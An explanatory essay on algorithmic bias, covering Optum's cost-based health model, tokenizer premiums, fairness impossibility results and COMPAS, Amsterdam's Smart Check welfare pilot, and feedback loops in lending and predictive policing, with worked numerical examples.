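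In a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, Optum still called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", saying that the cost model was only one of many pieces of information and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. The hospital's enrolment figures weaken this defence. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme, close to the 18.3 per cent that random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the figure to 26.9 per cent.

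According to the New York Civil Liberties Union, New York State officials asked UnitedHealth in 2019 to show that the software was not racially discriminatory. Five years after the study, Obermeyer told a Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that many developers claimed to predict "health needs" when their products predicted costs (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024).

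A federal rule adopted in 2024 requires the health organisations it covers to look for decision tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and then to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Optum's software left out race but used age and sex, so the rule appears to cover it. Compliance was due by 1 May 2025, but the American College of Radiology reported that changing priorities and a reorganisation of the health department had made enforcement plans unclear. A court has since struck down parts of the rule, but the Federal Register (2026) does not list the section on decision tools among them.

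As federal requirements narrow, Runquist (2026) urges hospital leaders to audit such tools before buying them, and provides a checklist and sample contract clauses in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*. Auditing the target may not require many records. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, researchers used 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available, to identify cost as the biased target and choose a fairer one.

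### Few records and a single cut-off

A model with a sound target can still make more mistakes about one group than another. Suppose developers need a single cut-off on a blood test for 900 patients from a majority and 100 from a minority. A cut-off of 50 misclassifies 5 per cent of the majority and 25 per cent of the minority, or 70 people in all. A cut-off of 40 misclassifies 15 per cent of the majority and 5 per cent of the minority, or 140 people. An algorithm that minimises total errors will choose 50. The developers can report 93 per cent accuracy, although the error rate is five times as high for the minority as for the majority.

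Small numbers also make the fault hard to detect. If the true error rate is 10 per cent, a test on 900 people will usually come within two percentage points of it. A test on 25 people could easily give any result from zero to just over 20 per cent.

Incomplete records can also make a model less accurate for some groups. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes a model for predicting asthma in children. Its balanced error rate, the average of its false positive and false negative rates, was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for better-off children. Relevant records were missing for 41 per cent of the poorer children and 24 per cent of the others.

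When a group has thin credit records, the bank's choice of threshold can exclude the whole group, including those who would repay. Suppose 200 long-standing residents and 200 recent arrivals apply for loans, and 160 in each group would repay. The residents have long credit histories, so the model can separate stronger applicants from weaker ones. It gives 100 of them a score of 0.95, and 95 of these would repay; it gives the other 100 a score of 0.65, and 65 would repay. The arrivals have hardly any history, so all 200 score 0.80. The scores are calibrated in both groups. If the bank sets a threshold of 0.85 for both groups, it refuses 65 of the 160 residents who would repay (41 per cent) and all 160 of the arrivals who would. If it lowers the threshold to 0.80, it accepts every arrival, and nothing changes for the residents.

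### Languages that need more tokens

Language models process text in *tokens*, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a *tokenizer* splits the text into these pieces. Developers usually build its vocabulary from strings that are common in a sample of text, so a frequent English word may be a single token while a word from a language that is rare in the sample breaks into several. Companies often charge by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number at once, so people who use that language may pay more for the same content and fit less of it into the model.

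In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. With OpenAI's 2024 tokenizer, the Amharic version took 6.76 times as many tokens as the English one, and the Yoruba version 3.14 times as many. With OpenAI's 2023 tokenizer, they had taken 9.99 and 4.63 times as many. The ratio for Hindi improved much more, from 5.41 to 1.53. With a tokenizer from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Chinese took only 0.84 times as many tokens as English, so a different vocabulary can reverse the disadvantage.

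Câmara runs a company that develops language models, and the Declaration is written in legal prose, not everyday language. But *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found a similar ratio for Bengali using technical lessons, 1.56 compared with Câmara's 1.69. At a ratio of 1.56, a model with room for 128,000 tokens can hold only as much Bengali text as would take about 82,000 tokens in English.

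Giving each language its own tokenizer does not remove the differences in token counts between languages. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) trained about 7,000 single-language tokenizers for 97 languages. Token counts for the same content still varied when the tokenizers had equal amounts of training text and equal vocabulary sizes. The gaps narrowed when each language had a vocabulary size suited to it or when tokens could run across the spaces between words.

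Extra tokens raise costs, but their effect on accuracy is less certain. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages, and average accuracy was 30 percentage points lower than in English. In all five subjects, each of the ten models whose tokens they could count tended to do worse in languages that needed more tokens per word, though only 12 of the 50 relationships remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Languages that need many tokens also tend to have little training text, and the study did not separate the two causes. The gap with English was smallest, at 15 points, for o1, an early model trained to reason before answering.

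Developers can repair some of these problems after training. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) added single tokens for characters that a model's vocabulary had split into several. In tests on 12 languages, the shorter encoding often left a small Llama model in much the same internal state as the original.

### Why equal treatment can mean unequal errors

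Even good data and careful design cannot always equalise errors between groups. The reason is arithmetical, and it involves four quantities. Take a model that marks some people as likely to reoffend:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of those who do not reoffend whom the model marks as high-risk.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of those who do reoffend whom the model marks as low-risk.
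- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of those marked high-risk who do reoffend.

In a group of N people, *p*N reoffend. The model correctly marks *p*N × (1 − FNR) of them as high-risk. These true positives make up the share PPV of everyone it marks, so the number of false positives is the number of true positives multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

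FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to show that if two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Equal PPV, called *predictive parity*, means that a high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups. The table applies the equation to two groups of 600 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each.

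| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People who reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Correctly marked high-risk | 210 | 84 |
| People who do not reoffend | 300 | 480 |
| Wrongly marked high-risk | 140 | 56 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 12% |

To bring group A's false positive rate down to group B's without changing PPV, the model would have to miss 82.5 per cent of the people in group A who reoffend. If it instead matched both of group B's error rates in group A, a high-risk label would be right 86 per cent of the time in group A and 60 per cent in group B. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the model produces no false positives.

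A score can be calibrated at every value and still lack predictive parity, which is measured at a single cut-off. With the bank's calibrated score and a threshold of 0.85, 35 per cent of the refused residents would default, compared with 20 per cent of the refused arrivals.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration can conflict with giving people who have the same outcome the same average score in each group. Suppose that, in both of two groups, risk scores average *a* among people who reoffend and *b* among people who do not. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate *p*, the share of its members who reoffend, so *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *p*. If the two groups have different base rates, this equation holds for both only when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which means perfect prediction.

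### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica studied people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as White defendants to have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

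Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, and Flores and colleagues showed that it was well calibrated. These properties are valuable because a judge does not know who will reoffend and needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant. If Northpointe had lowered Black defendants' scores to even out the errors, a given score would have meant a higher recorded risk for a Black defendant than for a White one.

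Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 of these defendants supports both sides' statistics. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants. If both groups had the same PPV and false negative rate, the equation would give Black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of White defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among White defendants. Some critics thought ProPublica's high-risk cut-off of 4 was too low and proposed 7, but the error rates were still clearly unequal at 7.

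The equation explains the gap but doesn't make it acceptable. Suppose courts give everyone marked high-risk the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Chouldechova shows that, among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between two groups equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the longest and shortest sentences. With the rates in the table and sentences ten months apart, people in group A who would not reoffend serve an average of three and a half months more than those in group B. If a high score instead brought extra support, as it does in some American probation work, a false positive would benefit the person who received it.

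The base rates are also open to question. Dobbe and colleagues ask how well arrest records represent actual crime in different parts of the population. If police record a larger share of the offences that Black people commit, part of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent comes from policing, and checking calibration against those records will not reveal it. Recorded crime would then be misleading in the same way as medical spending.

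### Could better engineering remove technical bias?

Dobbe and colleagues treat technical bias as a problem of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. A model represents a complicated phenomenon with a limited set of numbers, so it always loses some information. Its developers have to justify their choices at every step, from measuring the phenomenon to weighing errors, and they cannot do so from the data alone.

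Their account fits the health study well. Engineers can correct a random number generator, recalibrate a sensor or collect more records, but a more accurate predictor of spending would not have been fairer to Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues say that biases from a badly chosen target are fixable, and Optum's 84 per cent reduction supports them. The repair still depended on someone deciding that the programme should serve sick patients and not just those with high costs. It also left untested the hospitals' assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

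Limits on what people can know explain less about the scheduler, since Corbató's users could find out exactly how the queues worked and still disagree about whether they were fair. More knowledge also wouldn't resolve the conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates, unless it made prediction perfect.

Dobbe and colleagues also question whether crime should be treated as a prediction problem. They support a proposal by Barabas and colleagues to use machine learning to study the causes of crime instead of predicting who will commit it. Defendants would have no risk scores to dispute, but someone would still have to decide who gets bail. A judge who sorts defendants into high and low risk without a computer also has a false positive rate, and Chouldechova's equation applies to it too.

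## How does a system become biased after it is put into use?

A system that is fair at launch can become unfair later, even if nobody alters it. Friedman and Nissenbaum name three triggers for this emergent bias: new knowledge emerges in society that is not built into the system, people with different expertise start to use it, or people with different values do. Their example of different expertise is a cash machine that relies on written instructions. It works well for most customers, but if a bank installs it in a neighbourhood where many people cannot read, those people will be unable to use it.

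### Couples in the medical match

The American program that matches medical graduates with hospitals became biased against couples because the mix of graduates changed. When its designers drew up the rules in the early 1950s, few medical students were women, so few graduates were married to each other. The rules treated each graduate separately, with one list of preferences. Later, many more women graduated, and more couples needed two posts in the same city.

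For some years the organisers asked each couple to name a "leading member". They placed that person in the usual way, removed distant hospitals from the partner's list, and then placed the partner at one of the remaining hospitals. A couple could not say that they preferred two middling posts in Boston to one excellent post and one poor one. Friedman and Nissenbaum class this as emergent bias, although the change was in the applicants' circumstances, not in expertise or values.

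In the 1980s the organisers let couples rank pairs of posts. A stable matching always exists for single applicants, but Roth showed in 1984 that one may not exist when there are couples. Suppose two hospitals, City and County, have one post each. Ann and Ben are married and will accept posts only if Ann goes to City and Ben goes to County. Carla, who is single, prefers City but would accept County. City prefers Ann to Carla, and County prefers Carla to Ben.

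If Ann and Ben get the posts, Carla has none, and she and County would both prefer to be matched with each other. If Carla goes to County, City is empty, and she would rather be there. If she goes to City, the couple can displace her, because City prefers Ann and County has room for Ben. So no arrangement is stable. Since 1998, a redesigned program has generally found stable matchings in practice, but its designers could not guarantee couples what the old rules had guaranteed single graduates.

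### Case law the program did not know

The British nationality program could become biased if it isn't updated with new knowledge about the law. Its programmers translated the text of the 1981 Act, but judges also shape the law when they decide what a statute's words mean. Under the Act, a baby born in Britain is British if a parent is settled there. Being settled depends partly on being "ordinarily resident", a phrase the Act leaves largely to the courts to interpret. If a court interprets it more generously than before, some families gain a claim to citizenship, but a program that uses the older interpretation will keep rejecting them in every similar case.

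The harm also depends on who uses the program. An immigration lawyer would know about the ruling and disregard the answer, but a volunteer at an advice centre might believe it and tell the family that they had no claim.

### When users judge differently

A system can become biased when its users' values differ from those it was designed around, even if its facts are up to date and its users understand it. Friedman and Nissenbaum imagine mathematics software built around a competitive game. Pupils whose culture favours cooperation may do worse with it, though they are no worse at mathematics.

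Values often enter a model through its labels. A company that wants a model to remove abusive comments might write rules about what counts as abuse, pay people to label 50,000 comments by those rules, and train the model to predict the labels. Many older people know "queer" as an insult, while many younger people use it to describe themselves. If the rules list it as a slur, the model will learn to remove some harmless posts by the people the company meant to protect. Users in another country may disagree with the labels from the start, and users at home may come to disagree as usage changes. The reward models used to train chatbots have the same weakness, because they reflect the preferences that a particular group of raters had at a particular time.

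The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes surveys in which researchers asked more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain how officials should decide benefit claims. Participants could choose a human official and a longer wait, such as eight weeks, or a faster AI system with a 5 to 30 per cent higher risk of wrongly refusing a claim. People who received benefits rejected the AI system significantly more often than people who did not. Those who did not receive benefits also overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

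The participants were not labelling training data, and the surveys compare groups at one time rather than over years, but they still show why it matters whom a developer asks. About a fifth of the American sample received benefits. Suppose 60 per cent of non-recipients and 30 per cent of recipients would accept a faster but less accurate system. In a sample of 80 non-recipients and 20 recipients, 54 people would accept it. The developer could then report majority support for a system that 70 per cent of the people subject to it reject. Asking the 80 non-recipients to imagine themselves as recipients would not help much, because non-recipients in the surveys were bad at guessing what recipients wanted.

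### Three ways the data can shift

Dataset shift can make a model less accurate as well as less fair. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives three causes. A hospital may change the software that records patients' details, so that the same facts reach the model in a different form. Wealthier people with different illnesses may move into the area. Or a celebrity's diagnosis may prompt many more people to get tested for a rare disease. A system's own decisions can also change the data it later learns from.

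Statisticians classify shifts by what has changed. They write X for a person's features and Y for the outcome the model predicts. P(X) describes how common each combination of features is, and P(Y) how common the outcome is. P(Y|X), read as "the probability of Y given X", is how likely the outcome is for someone with particular features. The bank's loan model could meet any of these shifts:

- *Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. More self-employed people apply, but those with a given income and history are as likely to repay as before.
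- *Prior probability shift* is a change in P(Y) while people with the same outcome keep the same mix of features. In a recession more borrowers default, but defaulters still have the same kinds of records.
- *Concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X). A fault at a payment company causes thousands of missed payments, so a missed payment no longer indicates much about the borrower.

The categories overlap. In the recession, for example, an applicant with a given record is also more likely to default than before. A change in values is a form of concept shift when the outcome is itself a judgment, because people would now label the same comment differently.

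### A frozen rule

A change in the people a system assesses can create unequal treatment even if the code stays the same. Suppose an employer's software rejects everyone whose CV shows a career gap. Each year 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply. Half of each group are suited to the work, and career gaps are unrelated to suitability. At launch, 10 per cent of each group have a gap. A few years later, more women are leaving work to look after relatives, and the figure for women has risen to 30 per cent.

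| | Women at launch | Men at launch | Women later | Men later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a gap, all rejected | 100 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Selection rate | 90% | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Suited applicants rejected | 50 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 50 of 500 |

This is covariate shift, because only P(X) has changed. The rule was poor from the start, but equally poor for both groups, so it would have passed a fairness test at launch. Women's selection rate is now 78 per cent of men's, below the 80 per cent threshold that American employment regulators use as a rule of thumb for adverse impact.

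Concept shift could make even a useful rule unfair. Suppose that at launch only 30 of the 100 women with gaps were suited to the work, so a gap was some evidence that a woman was unsuited. If 120 of the 200 additional women are suited, then 150 of the 300 now are, the same proportion as among applicants generally. A gap no longer indicates whether a woman is suited to the work, but the software still rejects women for it.

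Some measures of fairness hold up better than others. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, consider what happens when an outcome becomes more common in one group than in another. If a share *p* of a group will default, the share of the group that a model flags as likely defaulters is:

share flagged = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

Suppose a model flags 80 per cent of defaulters (its true positive rate) and 10 per cent of good payers (its false positive rate) in each of two groups. If 10 per cent of each group default, it flags 17 per cent of each group. If a recession then raises defaults in one group to 30 per cent and these rates stay the same, the model flags 31 per cent of that group, and the share of its flags that are correct rises from 47 to 77 per cent. Nothing changes in the other group. The two groups no longer have equal selection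 rates or predictive parity (equal shares of correct flags), but their error rates are still equal.

Asiaee and Aryan prove that error rates stay the same under this kind of shift, provided that people with the same outcome in the same group keep the same mix of features. The career-gap example doesn't meet that condition because the CVs of women suited to the job changed, so the error rates diverged.

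### Does fairness at launch last?

Fairness measured at launch often changes, and it can improve as well as deteriorate. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained three models on operations at American veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then tested the models every quarter on operations from 2014 to 2023, using about 1.74 million cases in all. The accuracy gap between men and women grew in every model. In the pneumonia model, accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for White patients.

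The pneumonia model's calibration gap between men and women narrowed because its risk estimates got worse for men while staying about as well calibrated for women. Davis and colleagues also tested versions that they updated whenever calibration worsened across the whole population. Updating the pneumonia model helped men more than women, so the gap remained. Updating the readmission model, by contrast, returned the accuracy gap between the sexes to near its original size. Women accounted for only about 9 per cent of the operations, so the estimates for them are uncertain, and updates based on the whole population mostly reflect data from men.

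*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) describes property tax valuations that became fairer without being changed. Cook County, Illinois, values homes every three years, and it had long overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Liu measured this unfairness as a slope. A slope of zero means that cheap and expensive homes are valued at the same share of their sale price, and a more negative slope means that cheap homes are more heavily overvalued. In the southern suburbs, the slope moved from −0.46 to −0.38 while the 2017 valuations were still in force, because prices in cheap neighbourhoods were catching up with their inflated valuations. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth.

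A new machine learning model removed about half of the unfairness in Chicago in 2021. When the county used it in the southern suburbs in 2023, it had no detectable effect on the slope. Part of the unfairness there had already disappeared, and prices then stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, so the new valuations in those neighbourhoods were too high. Someone who studied only one of these areas could easily have credited or blamed the model for changes caused by the housing market.

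When people and software work together, it is harder to tell what has changed. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial platform for candidates and then choose a shortlist by hand. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The agency kept no record of search terms or of reasons for choosing people, and the platform's owner did not disclose how its matching worked. The audit therefore could not establish whether the platform, the staff or the candidates were responsible for the narrowing.

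### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a system for bias, corrected it, and then found a different bias in live use. The city began designing the system, Smart Check, in 2019 to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and investigators found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they examined, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigations burden even applicants who are cleared, because officials can demand their bank records, summon them to city hall and visit their homes.

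Smart Check used 15 inputs, including earlier benefit claims, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, also mentions income and housing. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up largely separate contributions from each input, so that staff could see what raised a score. Applicants who scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

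The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies a weakness in this choice. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice.

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it tried to equalise the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. The reporters' figures for the original model show that this choice of measure matters a great deal.

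| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, including the city's own, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because a larger share of the flags against them were mistaken.

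The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

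### Reweighting and the live pilot

To correct the bias by nationality, the developers *reweighted* the training data, so that some records counted more than others. Suppose 200 of 500 Western records and 300 of 500 non-Western records are labelled investigation-worthy. If nationality and the label were unrelated, each group would have 250 labelled records. Each labelled Western record therefore gets a weight of 250/200, or 1.25, and each labelled non-Western record gets 250/300, or 0.83. For unlabelled records the weights are reversed, with 0.83 for Western and 1.25 for non-Western. The algorithm then learns from weighted data in which the label is equally common in both groups.

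Reweighting can shift errors from one group to another. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues tested it in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), using 3,000 simulated datasets in which one group really did have more cases of an illness. When that group was a minority, reweighting added 6 percentage points to the share of its cases that the model missed. About three quarters of the apparent gain in fairness came from those extra misses, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

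In Amsterdam, reweighting removed most of the measured gap by nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, but the city had not examined it. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, had urged the city in March 2022 to drop the project, but the city went ahead.

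The live pilot of Smart Check covered nearly 1,600 applications in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city's register. Smart Check sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

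In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers, who were also known to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, resumed the screening. The register lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

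### Why did the bias reverse?

Lighthouse Reports has a good explanation for the excess of investigations. A model trained on records in which more than half the people deserve investigation will tend to score ordinary applicants too high. The threshold of 0.56 was therefore too low, and the city could have raised it.

The lower base rate alone cannot explain the reversal. A group's false positive share is its false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group who are not worth investigating. The figures in the table imply that this proportion was about 53 per cent among Dutch applicants and 40 per cent among non-Dutch ones. To equalise the false positive share on data like these, the reweighted model's false positive rate had to be about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. In a population where hardly anyone is worth investigating, those same rates would have put non-Dutch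 applicants at a disadvantage again, but the pilot found the opposite.

Reweighting is a more plausible cause of the reversal by nationality, because it pushed the bias in the direction of the reversal. But the reweighted model had appeared roughly unbiased on the earlier applications, and the bias by sex also reversed, although the developers had not reweighted by sex. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021 and 2022. Staff may also have judged them differently, and the city admitted that the investigation-worthy label was open to interpretation. An applicant counted as wrongly flagged only if someone decided that the flag was wrong, so a change in those decisions could have changed the measured bias even if the model behaved the same way.

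Chance may also have contributed. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and Smart Check had wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, the gap would have been well within the range that chance alone can produce. With rates of 20 and 24.4 per cent, it would have been just outside that range. The city gave the reporters totals instead of individual records, for data protection reasons, and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell these explanations apart.

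This makes "emergent" a doubtful label for much of what went wrong. The bias against non-Dutch applicants and men was present in testing, before the system had affected any applicants. The excess investigations appeared in use, but their cause was technical, and the city could have found it beforehand by comparing the training data with its ordinary caseload. The reversal was emergent if applicants or staff judgments had changed since the system was designed, and technical if the developers had fitted the correction too closely to one set of test cases. If it was largely chance, it may not have been a systematic bias.

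## What happens when a system learns from the effects of its own decisions?

Outside events such as a recession or a new court ruling can change a system's data, but so can the system's own decisions. Dobbe and colleagues explain emergent bias through *feedback loops*, cycles in which a system's decisions shape the data from which it later learns. In their simple model, a decision-maker acts on an environment, observes the response and updates its rules. In policing, the decision-maker is the police department and the environment is the city and its people. Bias can build up over many rounds, even if every update fits the available data correctly.

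### Round the loop

At the bank, the loop begins when the model scores an applicant and the bank accepts or refuses her. That decision affects what she and others do next, or what the bank can observe. The bank then retrains the model on the resulting records and uses the new version to score the next applicants.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish five loops by what the decision changes.

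| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | People from a group that the bank often refuses stop applying |
| Individual | The applicants themselves | A loan pays for training that raises the borrower's income |
| Feature | What the records show about them | Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The result the model predicts | A high interest rate makes a risky borrower more likely to default |
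| Model | Which cases enter the training data | The bank learns about repayment only from people it accepts |

### What a lender never sees

The model loop can distort a lender's data even if nobody changes their behaviour, because the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*.

Applications with no repayment record can far outnumber those with one. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Only 53,367 led to loans, so 86 per cent have no repayment record. LendingClub lent to none of the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660, so there are no borrowers in that range to compare them with.

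A lender tends to discover when it has been too generous but not when it has been too strict. Suppose a bank's model gives recent arrivals a score of 0.80, below the threshold of 0.85, when 90 per cent of them would repay. The bank refuses them all, so it never collects the repayment records that would show the score is too low. If the model instead scored them at 0.90 when only 80 per cent would repay, the bank would lend to them, record the defaults and correct the score when it next retrained the model. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) finds that lenders who approve only people above their current threshold can end up with a threshold that is too high, and so accept too few people from minority groups.

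Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, construct an extreme case. Applied to a bank, the case is one in which every applicant would repay, but one recorded feature is +1 for a tenth of them and −1 for the rest. The model multiplies this feature by a weight between zero and some maximum, and the bank lends if the result is zero or more. With any weight above zero, the bank lends only to the tenth with +1. They all repay, so retraining on their records pushes the weight to its maximum. If the bank could see that the other applicants would also have repaid, it would set the weight to zero and lend to everyone.

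Testing on past borrowers will not reveal the error, because the bank accepted all of them too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that such tests misrepresent the accuracy and fairness of lending models for the full pool of applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that comparing error rates between groups of accepted people also misses any disparity among the people the bank refused.

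Some lenders use *reject inference*, which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and recorded 169 defaults among them. It concludes that these data cannot determine the correction that reject inference is supposed to make. It also cites work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates in which repeated retraining with such methods could raise accuracy while *recall*, the share of real cases that a model catches, collapsed. Accuracy can rise while recall falls because defaults are rare. At the German bank, a model that predicted no defaults would have been right about 96 per cent of the accepted borrowers.

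### Two districts and an urn

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols produce new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this loop using an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory.

Suppose the urn holds 60 red balls for recorded crimes in district A and 40 black balls for recorded crimes in district B. Each morning the police draw a ball at random, send their only patrol to the matching district and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. They record nothing in the other district. Both districts actually have the same amount of crime, so a patrol has the same chance of finding a crime in either, say 10 per cent.

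The chance that a day adds a red ball is 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06, and the chance that it adds a black one is 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.04. New balls therefore tend to arrive in the ratio 60:40, like the balls already in the urn. After the first discovery the urn holds 101 balls, and the expected share of red ones is:

(0.6 × 61 + 0.4 × 60) / 101 = 0.6

The same calculation applies after every later discovery, so the expected share of patrols in A stays at 60 per cent however long the police collect data, even though A has only half of the crime.

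That figure is an average over many cities with the same starting records. In any one city, early luck moves the share up or down before it settles. Ensign and colleagues show that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. Its two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 60 and 40 balls, the share will usually settle between about 50 and 70 per cent. With 6 and 4, it could easily settle between 30 and 86 per cent, though the average is still 60 per cent.

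On average, this loop preserves the initial bias without making it worse. An analyst could not detect the bias from the crime log alone, because a city that patrolled both districts equally and really had 60 per cent of its crime in A would produce much the same log. This illustrates a warning by Dobbe and colleagues that situations with identical statistics can call for completely different judgments about fairness.

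### When one district has slightly more crime

The loop does run away when crime rates differ. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. If the urn starts with red and black balls in a ratio of 60:40, the daily chance of adding a red ball is 0.06 and the chance of adding a black one is 0.044. Red's expected share of new balls is about 58 per cent, less than its 60 per cent share of the urn. The same is true at every later stage, so red's share drifts towards zero. Ensign and colleagues prove that the police will end up sending every patrol to B, whereas dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give A about 48 per cent.

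When the rates are this close, the drift is so slow that B's record would have to grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of red to black balls halved. The drift is much faster when the rates are further apart and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the first district, although it should have received only 57 per cent of them.

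Calls from residents weaken the loop because they add records from districts that no patrol has visited. Ensign and colleagues stress that these calls do not remove the distortion entirely, but it can become very small. If calls and discoveries count equally, and both match the true rates of 10 and 11 per cent, then under their equation A receives 46.4 per cent of patrols in the long run, compared with the correct share of 47.6 per cent.

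To repair the estimate, Ensign and colleagues correct each discovery for how often the police were there to make it. If patrols go to A on 60 per cent of days and to B on 40 per cent, the police discard 60 per cent of their discoveries in A and 40 per cent of those in B. With equal crime, the daily chance of a new ball is now the same for both colours:

- red: 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.024
- black: 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.024

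The urn therefore moves towards an even split. With crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the chances become 0.024 and 0.0264, which are in the correct ratio of 10 to 11.

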